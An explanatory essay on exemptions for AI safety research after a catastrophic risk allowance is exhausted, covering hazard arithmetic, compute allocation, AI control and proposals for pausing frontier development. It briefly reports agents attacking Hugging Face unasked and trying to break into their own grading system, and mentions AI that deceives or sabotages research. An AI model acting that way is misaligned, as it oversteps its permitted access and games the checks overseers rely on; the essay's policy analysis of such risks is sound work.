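# Exemptions for risk-reducing AI work after a catastrophic risk allowance is used up

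## What a catastrophic risk allowance is and what happens when it runs out

A catastrophic risk allowance is a fixed limit on the total probability of catastrophe that AI development may add over a stated period. Each month of work on the most capable AI systems adds some estimated chance of catastrophe. Assessors keep a running total, and the work has to stop when the total reaches the limit. The remaining question is what work, if any, may continue after that.

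People define "catastrophe" differently. One AI company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reserves the word for outcomes with "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects". In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) counts only the irreversible loss of human control over AI. Whoever writes an allowance has to choose a definition first, because a five percent limit is tight if it covers every attack that could kill thousands of people and very loose if it covers only the end of humanity.

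The allowance is exhausted when the estimated risk already taken equals it. Exhaustion triggers a halt on frontier AI work, which means work on general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. An activity is exempt, and may continue during the halt, if a decision-maker has judged that it lowers risk on balance, including its side effects. Fixing a security hole in the servers that hold a model could plausibly qualify. Training a stronger model is a poor candidate for exemption, although its developer may well argue that the model would help with safety.

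No law set an allowance of this kind for AI as of late 2026. Existing rules mostly depend on what a particular model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The usual trigger in those policies is a capability threshold, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Eight of the policies include conditions for halting development, but these depend on whether the safeguards match the model, so a company could avoid triggering them month after month while the total risk climbed. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they set such thresholds, and the European Union's Code of Practice has its signatories define tiers of risk, also in terms of capability.

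American federal policy was even less developed. In June 2026 it consisted of an executive order, a draft bill and company proposals such as the OpenAI blueprint examined in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). That September, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord, promising to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, with independent auditors checking the controls. As Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the accord does not specify how much computing power should go to safety research.

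Capability thresholds are preferred partly for practical reasons. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes limits on risk itself as more principled but harder to apply. The unsolved problems listed in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) include how to define acceptable risk and how to track risk that builds up across many developers, and an allowance requires solving both.

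### How quickly an allowance runs out

Suppose the estimated risk is 1 percent a month, which is also the example cap per company in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group. The chance of getting through one month without a catastrophe is then 0.99, and the chance of getting through *n* months is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The risk added is whatever remains:

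risk added after *n* months = 1 − 0.99^*n*

At 1 percent a month, the cumulative risk reaches 4.9 percent after five months and 5.9 percent after six, so a 5 percent allowance lasts just over five months. Over a full year, the risk is 1 − 0.99^12, or 11.4 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because a first catastrophe can happen in a given month only if none has happened before. Gan reaches nearly the same answer with hazard rates, which are convenient because they can be added. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of 1 − e^−0.12, or about 11 percent.

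| Estimated risk per month | Time until a 5 percent allowance runs out | Risk added in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | 25.6 months | 2.4 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 10.2 months | 5.8 percent |
| 1 percent | 5.1 months | 11.4 percent |
| 2 percent | 2.5 months | 21.5 percent |

The date of the halt therefore depends heavily on the monthly risk estimate. If two assessors' monthly estimates differ by a factor of ten, so will their estimates of how long the allowance lasts. Existing risk estimates are far apart. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75 percent chance of losing control during an 18-month sprint from automated coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Gan also cites a forecasting group's estimate of a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. These estimates answer somewhat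 different questions over different periods, but a gap this large would remain however the question was worded.

How long an allowance lasts, and how much risk it permits, also depends on whose risk counts toward it. If three companies each add an independent 1 percent a month, they use up a shared allowance of 5 percent in about 1.7 months. If each company has its own 5 percent allowance, all three can continue for about five months, adding a combined risk of over 14 percent.

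The allowance limits the total risk a developer takes, and it was set before anyone knew the outcome, so past risk counts even if it caused no harm. After five months with nothing going wrong, a developer might object that the risk it has already taken should no longer count. The objection has some merit, since only future risk can still hurt anyone. But if the developer received a fresh 5 percent after every such period, its total risk would have no limit.

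### Why a halt still carries risk

AI poses two kinds of risk, and halting development stops only the second. State hazard is the risk per month of having a model of a given capability in use, since criminals can misuse it or it can act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the risk of each advance to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how much capability increases, not on how long the increase takes.

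The distinction between state risks and step risks seems to go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The entry's example of a state risk is an asteroid strike. The longer humanity goes without a way to deflect asteroids, the greater the chance that one hits, so there is some reason to hurry. Delay by itself neither raises nor lowers a step risk.

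During a halt nobody trains a stronger model, so step hazard falls to zero, but the models already in use still carry their state hazard. If we assume that hazard is 0.2 percent a month, a year of halt adds a risk of 1 − 0.998^12, or about 2.4 percent. Gan's scenario begins from a similar figure, about 0.24 percent a month, which is also unmeasured and comes from other people's judgments and assumptions about how to split them.

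This is much better than 11.4 percent, but the risk during the halt comes on top of an allowance that is already used up. If development uses up the 5 percent allowance and then stops for a year, the total risk reaches about 7.3 percent, which exceeds the limit the halt was supposed to enforce. To keep the total within 5 percent over a full year, a regulator has to leave room for the risk during the halt, and on these numbers would have to start the halt after about 3.4 months instead of 5.1.

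Suppose a safety team is exempt from the halt, and its work adds a risk of 0.02 percent a month. If the team finds a way to halve the state hazard after three months, the year adds about 1.7 percent of risk, compared with 2.4 percent under a complete stop. If it finds nothing, the year adds about 2.6 percent, slightly more than a complete stop would. These numbers are invented, but any real case will involve the same trade-off between a small, fairly certain increase in risk and a larger reduction that may never come.

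The benefit can also come after the halt, because knowledge about how to align or test models will still be useful when development resumes and may make the next step less dangerous. An assessor who counts only the benefits during the halt will miss this.

How much an exemption can achieve during the halt depends on how the risk divides between the two hazards, and sources disagree about this. The EA Forum entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. If that is right, a complete stop is almost perfectly safe while it lasts, and exempt work can help only by preparing for the next advance. Gan assumes an even split. State hazard also rises with capability, because a stronger model in use can do more damage, so a later halt leaves more risk in place than an earlier one. That would make the case for exemptions strongest when the models available to do the exempt work are also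 the most dangerous.

Economists have faced a more general form of this problem. Much of the earlier work on technology and existential risk assumed that halting development carried no risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that this assumption is wrong once any risky technology exists, because further development may bring protective inventions sooner and may make society rich enough to spend more on safety. Their argument gives a reason to doubt that stopping everything is the safest course, but it concerns technology as a whole, so it can't be used to decide which AI projects should continue.

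### Where a laboratory's compute goes

Most candidates for exemption need compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. A frontier laboratory uses compute in three ways. It runs finished models for customers to answer questions, write code and do other paid work (inference). It does capability research, which involves training stronger models and testing better methods. It also does safety research, which includes alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing.

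These uses correspond roughly to the two hazards. Capability research produces the steps, while serving customers prolongs state hazard by keeping models in use. Safety research reduces both hazards when it works, though some of it also makes models more capable. All three uses compete for the same chips, so halting capability research frees a large amount of compute, which can then go to customers or safety research, or sit idle.

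Gan reports that Anthropic's registration statement, which a company files before it sells shares to the public, implies that at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. The rest, at least 73 percent, went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Estimates that Gan also cites put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025.

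Safety research is by far the smallest of the three. Anthropic estimated it at about 6 percent of research compute, using best-effort labels from a single week. The company runs and assesses its compute as one pool, without separate accounts for each workload. A regulator who exempted safety research would therefore struggle to determine how much of it the laboratory did before the halt, and so whether a sudden increase was real safety work or relabeled capability work.

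### A working rule of the same form

Software companies already use a rule that sets an allowance, halts work when it runs out, and exempts some work from the halt. Google calls the allowance an error budget. Each online service has a reliability target, called a service-level objective (SLO), and the budget is the amount of failure the target permits. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes how this might work for a fictional game service. If the target is 99.9 percent and the service receives a million requests in four weeks, 1,000 of them may fail. While failures stay within that limit, engineers can release new code as they please.

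Once failures over the preceding four weeks exceed the budget, the team "will halt all changes and releases" until the service is back within its target. The exceptions are security fixes and "P0" issues, Google's name for bugs so serious that everyone drops other work. Thurgood's reason for the halt is that changes cause roughly 70 percent of outages. Halting them removes the largest source of failure but leaves the errors that occur even when nothing is changed, much as an AI halt removes step hazard but leaves state hazard.

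Under the policy, the team must work on reliability if its own bug used up the budget, but may continue building features if a company-wide network fault did. If a single incident uses more than 20 percent of the budget, the team must investigate and fix the root cause. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation or what it requires. Thurgood adds that the policy gives teams permission to concentrate on reliability and is not a punishment.

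Google has worded the exemption in more than one way. Thurgood's version exempts any security fix and any fix for a top-priority bug. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* exempts urgent security fixes and bug fixes that address a cause of the increased errors, so an urgent fix for an unrelated bug would have to wait. A 2015 article about Google's practice in the magazine ;login: mentions only critical bug fixes. The *Best Practices* wording is harder to use for unrelated work because it ties exempt bug fixes to the problem that caused the halt.

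Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing new features during a freeze, the changes pile up, and a run of broken releases is almost inevitable when the freeze ends. Similarly, if a halt stopped AI companies from training new models but let them keep storing up improvements, step hazard would return in one large jump when the halt was lifted.

A catastrophic risk allowance differs from an error budget in two ways. An error budget refills as old failures drop out of the four-week window, so a frozen service regains room to make changes just by running normally. Waiting does not restore any of a catastrophic risk allowance, and state hazard keeps adding to the total during an AI halt for as long as the models stay in use.

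The other, more serious difference is that a neutral monitoring system can count failed requests, whereas nobody can count catastrophes in this way and adjust afterwards. As the AI Futures Project argues, checks after the fact are useless when a single failure is irreversible, so assessors have to estimate the risk in advance. They have little evidence to work from. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that the main obstacle is listing the possible disasters, before anyone assigns probabilities, because analysts have not even anticipated many of them. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, after which decision-makers combine the results. An allowance could use these totals, but they would omit any disaster that no one had thought to describe.

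## Deciding whether to allow any exemptions

When an allowance runs out, the regulator must choose between a complete stop and a stop with exemptions. Under a complete stop, companies may keep serving customers with finished models, but all research on frontier models ends, including safety research. Exemptions allow some of that research to continue. The regulator could also order companies to switch their models off, which would remove most of the state hazard but also end every service that depends on those models.

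Much of the case for exemptions concerns what happens after the halt. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates three things that safe development requires: safety progress (the ability to develop the next level of capability safely), risk evaluation (tracking and forecasting the danger) and capability restraint (the ability to hold development back). A complete stop provides only restraint. If researchers learn nothing while it lasts, development resumes with the same methods and the same poor risk estimates. Leicht (2026), writing about pauses in general in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress only to resume it later from a worse position.

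### What researchers could learn during a halt

When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, some opponents argued that it would harm alignment research. Researchers make progress by trying a method on a model, watching it fail and correcting it. A pause would have limited them to GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, and weaker models, all of which existing methods already controlled fairly well. The opponents pointed out that alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and argued that most of the theory from those years turned out to be of little use.

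The historical comparison is weak because a halt would leave researchers with the strongest model yet built, and they had nothing like it before 2020. The argument also goes further than anyone drafting an exemption would want, because if alignment research needs ever stronger models, developers would have to keep training them and there would be no halt at all. The argument does support letting researchers use the strongest existing model, which a complete stop would prohibit.

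That access was much more useful by 2026. Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, agrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023, and compares alignment work on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are far more informative because they can act as agents, deceive people and attack computer systems. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to, and tried to break into the system that graded their performance. Researchers could not have studied this kind of failure in 2023 because the models of that time were not capable of it.

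Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This supports using a halt for safety research, but Amodei opposes a halt and proposes slowing capability gains while training continues. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

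Critics have attacked this position for several reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic decide what counts as exempt, but it doesn't address whether the research would work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, and thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. If Lifland is right, a one-year halt with exempt research would end with the main problem unsolved, which is a stronger reason to lengthen the halt than to forbid research during it.

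Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour isn't enough and the driver has to stop. But a halt that exempts safety research still counts as stopping, as long as the research doesn't advance AI development.

State hazard is a separate reason to allow exemptions, because while models stay in use during a halt, only research or tighter security can reduce this hazard. One objection is that the company could instead withdraw the most dangerous model from use. This would work well against accidents and misuse through the company's own service, but it wouldn't affect copies that had already been stolen.

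Exempt research can also add to the hazard it is meant to reduce, because researchers have to run the model to study it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, which many regulators would class as safety testing. Regulators therefore need to consider the danger of the tests themselves when deciding whether to exempt testing.

### Letting AI systems do the alignment research

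The sharpest disagreement is about using AI systems to do alignment research, rather than only studying them. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team for this purpose and later disbanded it. Anthropic's Alignment Science team has made this use of AI a key focus. If it works, thousands of copies of a model could do years of research in months, and a short halt might be enough.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, call this plan "an irresponsible gamble". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt AI development, possibly for decades. They argue that the problem looks hard, so early human-level systems may not solve it quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them means taking more of the risk that the research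 is meant to remove. They also doubt that anyone could trust the early systems. For the plan to work, either the systems must already be aligned, meaning that they are really trying to help, or people must be able to get useful work out of systems that are not. The researchers think both are unlikely and that it would be hard to justify confidence in either.

They concede that the plan might work if companies had a detailed version and acted far more cautiously than the field does now. They said in November 2025 that no company had published such a version, and a year later Lifland still called the companies' plans "nebulous".

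The doubt about AI systems' ability has weakened since the paper was written. Amodei reports that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Systems that can do that can probably contribute something to alignment research. The doubt about whether they can be trusted remains, and it grows as they become more capable. Tests often expose faulty code written by an AI system, but a fault in its proposal for aligning a stronger system may not show until someone has built that system.

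Supporters of automation can reply that researchers don't need to trust a system completely to use its work, because they can restrict its access, monitor it and have people check the results. This is the idea behind AI control, a research programme that aims to get useful work from systems that may be misaligned. The approach works much better for small, checkable tasks, such as writing test cases, than for deciding whether a new alignment method is sound.

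How much to rely on automation also depends on how long the halt can last. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, considers a world in which no global pause is possible and careful companies are only a few months ahead of careless ones. Alexander proposes that the careful companies use their lead for alignment research at the last possible moment, with the help of AI that is almost superintelligent, and calls this a dangerous plan for a situation with no better ones. People can't do the work unaided in two or six months, but they could in the decades that Scher and colleagues want.

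Neither position calls for abandoning alignment research. Even Scher and colleagues suggest that a halt might end only after alignment researchers had spent years building a track record of solving problems, so their research would have to continue during the halt. A regulator can accept Scher and colleagues' warning about automation and still exempt human researchers who study existing models.

### Enforcing a complete stop

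A complete stop is easier to enforce than one that exempts safety research. Gan lists what an inspector would have to observe under each kind of pause. If all compute is used to serve customers, the inspector must establish that none is used to train or improve models. If the freed compute goes to safety research, the inspector must establish that dedicated capability research has stopped and that the freed compute is actually used for safety research. Inspectors can plausibly tell training from serving customers by looking at how chips are used, but safety research and capability research can look identical from outside.

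If an exempt project produced small algorithmic improvements as a by-product, they would accumulate and weaken the halt that was protecting the project. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. After two years at that rate, a forbidden model would need only a ninth of the computation, and inspectors would have to watch much smaller groups of chips. This is why Scher and colleagues want to ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence.

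However, a complete stop is less simple than it once was. Scher and colleagues themselves say that once a finished model can do much of the work of AI development, rules have to cover how people use models as well as how they train them. A company could claim to be serving customers while its own staff used the model to design a successor, so an inspector would have to look at what the model was doing even with no exemptions in force.

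Some researchers accept this burden. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute and that independent auditors verify the figures. Regulators would then shift compute away from capability research without ending it. In their example, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of compute, while customers' share rises from 19 to 51 percent and other research, which includes safety, rises from 4 to 11 percent. They estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover. Auditors who could verify these categories could also police a halt with exemptions, but if they can't verify them, both schemes fail.

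### A pause with and without safety research

Gan's model of the 18-month sprint that begins with automated coding can be used to quantify the choice. In the model, a laboratory allocates 45 percent of its compute to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. Total compute doubles every six months.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces every later hazard:

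hazard = hazard without safety knowledge × e^−*S*

Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to *S* halves the hazard. Because knowledge accumulates, research done now also protects against models that don't exist yet. In Gan's scenario, a month of research at the usual 5 percent share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

Extra compute speeds up learning, with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since a laboratory also learns by studying the models its customers use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, *s*:

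speed of learning, relative to usual = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(*s* / 0.05)

If all compute serves customers, *s* is zero and learning continues at half its usual speed. If the 50 percent freed from capability research goes to safety, *s* is 0.55 and learning runs at 2.16 times its usual speed. Even if all compute goes to safety, learning runs at only 2.74 times its usual speed.

On Gan's full-speed path, a 5 percent allowance would run out after about 6.8 months, when the model in use has a state hazard of about 0.6 percent a month. The table below applies Gan's formulas to a 12-month halt starting then, after which development resumes along the path it would otherwise have taken.

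| What happens during the halt | Risk during the 12 months | Total risk, from the start of the scenario to its end |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns anything | 6.9 percent | 77 percent |
| All compute serves customers | 5.4 percent | 59 percent |
| Freed compute goes to safety research | 2.8 percent | 20 percent |

Doing safety research instead of serving customers roughly halves the risk during the halt, but most of the benefit comes after development resumes. A halt without any learning raises the risk slightly above the 75 percent from never stopping, because it only adds a year of state hazard. Even a 20 percent risk is four times the allowance, so a regulator enforcing the limit could not let development resume after this halt.

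Whether a halt reduces risk also depends on when it begins. By the end of Gan's full-speed path, state hazard alone is about 0.6 a month, so a one-month halt would carry a 45 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan finds that a short pause no longer reduces total risk if it begins after month 14.8 when all compute serves customers, or after month 16.7 when the freed compute goes to safety.

### How much safety research would have to achieve

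Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise both low danger and a short delay. The danger limit caps the monthly hazard at 0.0492 for three companies combined. The delay limit is 12 months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up if the frontier stood still. An allowance limits total risk rather than monthly risk, but Gan notes that the same arithmetic would apply to a limit on the total.

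1. Without safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate, the average wait for a catastrophe would be about 11 days.
2. This is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
3. With all compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.
4. The laboratory has 30 months in total, made up of the original 18 and the permitted delay of 12.

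The research therefore fits only if it is productive enough. At 0.57 times the productivity Gan assumes, it takes 30 months instead of 17.2. Below that level, no policy can satisfy both promises. Reaching that level doesn't guarantee that a policy can satisfy both, because the laboratory also needs compute to develop its models.

Under Gan's best-performing policy, learn-then-replay, the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research for the first 12 months and does not advance its models. Its compute quadruples over that year, so it can then repeat the original development path using 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. The rest goes to safety, and customers get nothing until month 30. The policy reduces the value of services over five years by 13 percent.

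Learn-then-replay keeps both promises as long as productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed value, which Gan calls its productivity bound. At the assumed value, it leaves a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. At the productivity bound, it leaves an 8 percent risk.

The policy resembles a halt with a very broad exemption for safety research, but it starts before the models become very dangerous, and the laboratory follows the plan perfectly. A real halt might lack these two advantages.

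### If the research is less productive

The inputs to these calculations are judgments. The AI Futures Project is Gan's source for the 18-month period, the 75 percent risk, and the belief that a strict safety regime would cut that risk to about 40 percent. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and works backwards to find how productive safety research must be for the pause to have this effect, which gives the figure of 8.3 percent a month. The model therefore cannot serve as evidence that safety research works, because Gan assumes from the start that it does. The model can show how much the results depend on that assumption.

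The next table shows by how many percentage points a 12-month pause lowers the 75 percent risk under different assumptions. Gan starts each pause on the date when it is most useful.

| Assumption | All compute serves customers | Freed compute goes to safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's scenario | 12.3 | 54.8 |
| Research half as productive | 8.2 | 35.0 |
| Research a quarter as productive | 6.4 | 20.8 |
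| Half of the knowledge carries over to the strongest models | 9.5 | 41.9 |
| A fifth of safety compute advances capability | 12.3 | 48.7 |

The pause with safety research does better in every row, by a factor of at least three. Its advantage shrinks as the research becomes less productive. At zero productivity, two pauses that start on the same date have the same effect on risk, however the compute is used.

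The fourth row addresses a common objection to exemptions, that research on today's newest model may not carry over to stronger ones, since a method could work because the current model is too weak to get around it. In Gan's scenario, losing half of the knowledge reduces the benefit by about a quarter, so the objection is serious but not decisive. Nobody knows whether half is the right fraction, and if stronger models defeated the old methods altogether, the loss would be nearly total.

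This uncertainty also affects when research is best done. Alexander's preference for waiting until the last moment makes sense if researchers learn more from stronger models and lose some of what they learned early on. Gan tests a case in which research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of early knowledge is lost. The best time for a year's pause then moves from the start to month 9.2, but waiting lowers the risk by only about 3 percentage points more than pausing immediately. If only one of the two conditions holds, waiting lowers the risk by almost no more than pausing immediately.

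The last row is less reassuring than it looks, because if a fifth of safety compute advances capability, Gan's formula implies that capability research continues at nearly half its usual speed throughout the pause. The result may still be better than serving customers.

In Gan's model, the worst exempt research can do is waste compute or speed up capability progress somewhat. The model leaves out dangerous experiments, stolen results and AI researchers that sabotage their own work, so it makes exemptions look better than a complete accounting would.

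### When each choice is better

A simple comparison can bring those omitted harms back in. Following Gan's reasoning, a month of exempt research is worth allowing if

extra knowledge gained × hazard still ahead > extra hazard from the research

"Hazard still ahead" means the total hazard that development will bring if it resumes as before. In the example of the 5 percent allowance, it is about 1.34. Moving the freed compute from customers to safety adds about 0.14 to the stock of knowledge in a month, which avoids about 0.19 of hazard, so the research would be worthwhile even if it were very dangerous. The margin is this large because the example assumes a 75 percent risk. If the hazard still ahead were only 0.05, the research would be worthwhile only if it added no more than about 0.7 percent risk a month. If it were also a quarter as productive, the limit would be under 0.2 percent.

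People who expect AI development to be very dangerous therefore have the most to gain from exempt research, although they often favour the strictest stop. They can oppose an exemption without contradicting themselves if they think the research would achieve almost nothing or would itself be very dangerous. Scher and colleagues make both claims in their case against automation.

A complete stop is the better choice if inspectors can't tell safety research from capability research, because much of the exempt compute could then go towards the next model. It is also better if the only useful research depends on AI systems that nobody can supervise properly. If development will never resume, there are no future models to prepare for, so exempt research can help only by making existing models safer. Withdrawing the most dangerous of those models might achieve the same thing at less risk.

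Allowing exemptions is better than halting all work when something outside the regulator's control, such as a rival catching up, will end the halt. Without risk-reducing work, the halt uses up the available time and leaves the next step in development as dangerous as before. The case for exemptions is even stronger if dangerous models stay in use and inspectors can see what the exempt teams are doing.

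A regulator who can't tell which situation applies could begin by exempting people who study existing models in secure conditions without using AI agents to run the research. This work requires the least trust, and it would start to show how productive safety research is, which nobody can find out during a complete stop.

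## Choosing which activities a halt leaves running

Besides the study of existing models, a regulator has to rule on whether customers may keep using them, whether engineers may retrain them to fix faults, and whether laboratories may train new ones, or at least small ones for experiments. No government has listed what may continue after an allowance runs out. The closest guides are three proposals for slowing AI development and two pauses that companies imposed on themselves in 2026.

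The strictest proposal is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress towards superintelligence worldwide. The AI Futures Project offers the American government four options: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for certain uses, an age limit on the models that help with AI research, and a cap on risk. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants the government to prepare to move resources out of the most dangerous automated AI research.

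OpenAI explained its pause in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant passage. Neither company paused because it had used up a catastrophic risk allowance, since neither had one. These pauses show which work a laboratory is willing to stop under its own rules, but they are weaker evidence about a halt that a regulator imposes.

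Comparing them requires three technical terms. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is measured by the number of FLOP it uses. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a later stage, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding.

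| Proposal or pause | What stops | What may continue | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, draft agreement | Training runs above 10^24 FLOP; research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify | Use of current models; runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, with approval and monitoring; smaller runs, with neither | Solutions to the critical alignment problems, possibly after decades |
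| AI Futures Project, temporary pause | All improvement of frontier models, including internal ones | Serving outside customers | A scheme under which training can resume |
| AI Futures Project, compute shares | Most capability research | For example, 70 percent of compute for customers, 25 percent for published safety research and 5 percent for capability research | No fixed end; regulators adjust the shares |
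| AI Futures Project, age limit | Use of models less than about nine months old for AI research | Training, and research by people and older models | No fixed end |
| AI Futures Project, risk cap | Anything that takes a company over, say, 1 percent risk a month | Anything that fits under the cap | No fixed end; regulators adjust the cap |
| IFP, reallocation | Nothing outright; incentives draw compute and staff away from the riskiest automated research | Customer use, new applications, safety research, work on society's resilience, less risky capability research | Safety advances that let the automated research continue |
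| OpenAI's pause | RL on its latest models for two weeks; its largest planned RL run; many jobs involving its Astra model | Products, smaller training runs, evaluations, most research | Better security for each job; more evidence of alignment for the largest run |
| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Current models; smaller-scale research and development | The company's own satisfaction with its safety and security |

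### Where the proposals draw the line

Scher and colleagues draw the line mainly by the size of training runs. Their upper threshold is low even by the standards of 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The agreement would let people keep using both models but would ban training another on that scale.

A limit on chips supports the limit on training. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips in one place. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A university group could therefore train small models without asking anyone, but a forbidden run on an unmonitored cluster would take a very long time.

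However, the size of a training run becomes a less reliable guide to capability as algorithms improve. If they kept improving at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a run at the upper threshold could match DeepSeek-R1 about 15 months after that model's training, and a run at the lower threshold could do so after about five and a half years. Article VIII of the draft bans some research and controls other research to slow that improvement. Article IV makes exceptions for safety evaluations and some other uses.

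The training rules' three levels (free, approved and banned) are a useful pattern for exemptions. A regulator with only two levels must either examine every small experiment or leave some large ones unexamined. A middle level lets the regulator spend its time on the projects most likely to matter, although the regulator must lower the thresholds as algorithms improve.

The AI Futures Project's temporary pause has a much simpler rule. Companies could use their compute only to serve outside customers and would leave the rest idle. The group thinks the government could impose this pause with little preparation because inspectors would have only one permitted use to recognise.

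A halt that simple also prevents the company's own safety team from running the models. The AI Futures Project says that including safety research in the pause is desirable if possible, but more complicated, because safety research is hard to tell from capability research, and even genuine safety research produces some capability gains as a side effect.

Read literally, a customers-only rule could also stop a company from monitoring its own models, because monitoring isn't customer service in the ordinary sense. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20 percent as much compute as the activity it monitors. A company that monitored everything this way would use about a sixth of its compute on monitoring. A customers-only rule should therefore say explicitly that monitoring is allowed.

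Safety research gets its own allocation under the compute shares. The AI Futures Project would rely mostly on publication to discourage misuse of that allocation, and would start it at about 5 percent, which would be tolerable even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. Its projections for the later 25 percent share assume that spillover from safety research is worth another 5 percentage points of capability research. The plan openly allows only 5 percent for capability research, so the spillover would double the effective amount. A regulator who exempts a large safety programme should therefore expect spillover to matter even if companies follow the rules.

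The age limit instead applies to the AI systems doing the research. Companies could train a new model but couldn't use it to help build the next one until it was about nine months old. The AI Futures Project would ideally include carve-outs for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complex or too easy to game. That is reasonable for an age limit, since safety researchers could still use older models and would eventually get the newest one. It would be harder to justify in a long halt, where refusing a carve-out might mean that nobody studied the newest model at all.

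Of the four options, the risk cap most resembles an allowance, but it renews every month, so it doesn't limit total risk over time. The cap also doesn't need a separate list of exemptions, because a company may do anything that keeps its total risk for the month low enough. The AI Futures Project acknowledges a drawback of this flexibility, which is that the cap rewards companies for lowering risk soon and may give them too little reason to do long-run safety research. A separate exemption can correct for that by counting benefits that come after the halt.

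The group originally described a well-run risk cap as its ideal. By December 2026, Lifland, who writes for the same group, preferred caps on the compute used for AI research to rules that depend on judging each company's safety case. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei, by contrast, wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. This difference matters for exemptions because a compute cap lets some work continue without anyone judging its safety, while an exemption for risk-reducing work always requires that judgment.

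IFP's plan is the most permissive. The government would identify which automated research poses severe risks and set thresholds in advance. If research crossed a threshold, officials would consider incentives to move compute and staff to wider use of existing AI or to research that makes further automation safer. Wider use would include specialised applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. The safety research would either improve the models or make society more resilient to what they can do.

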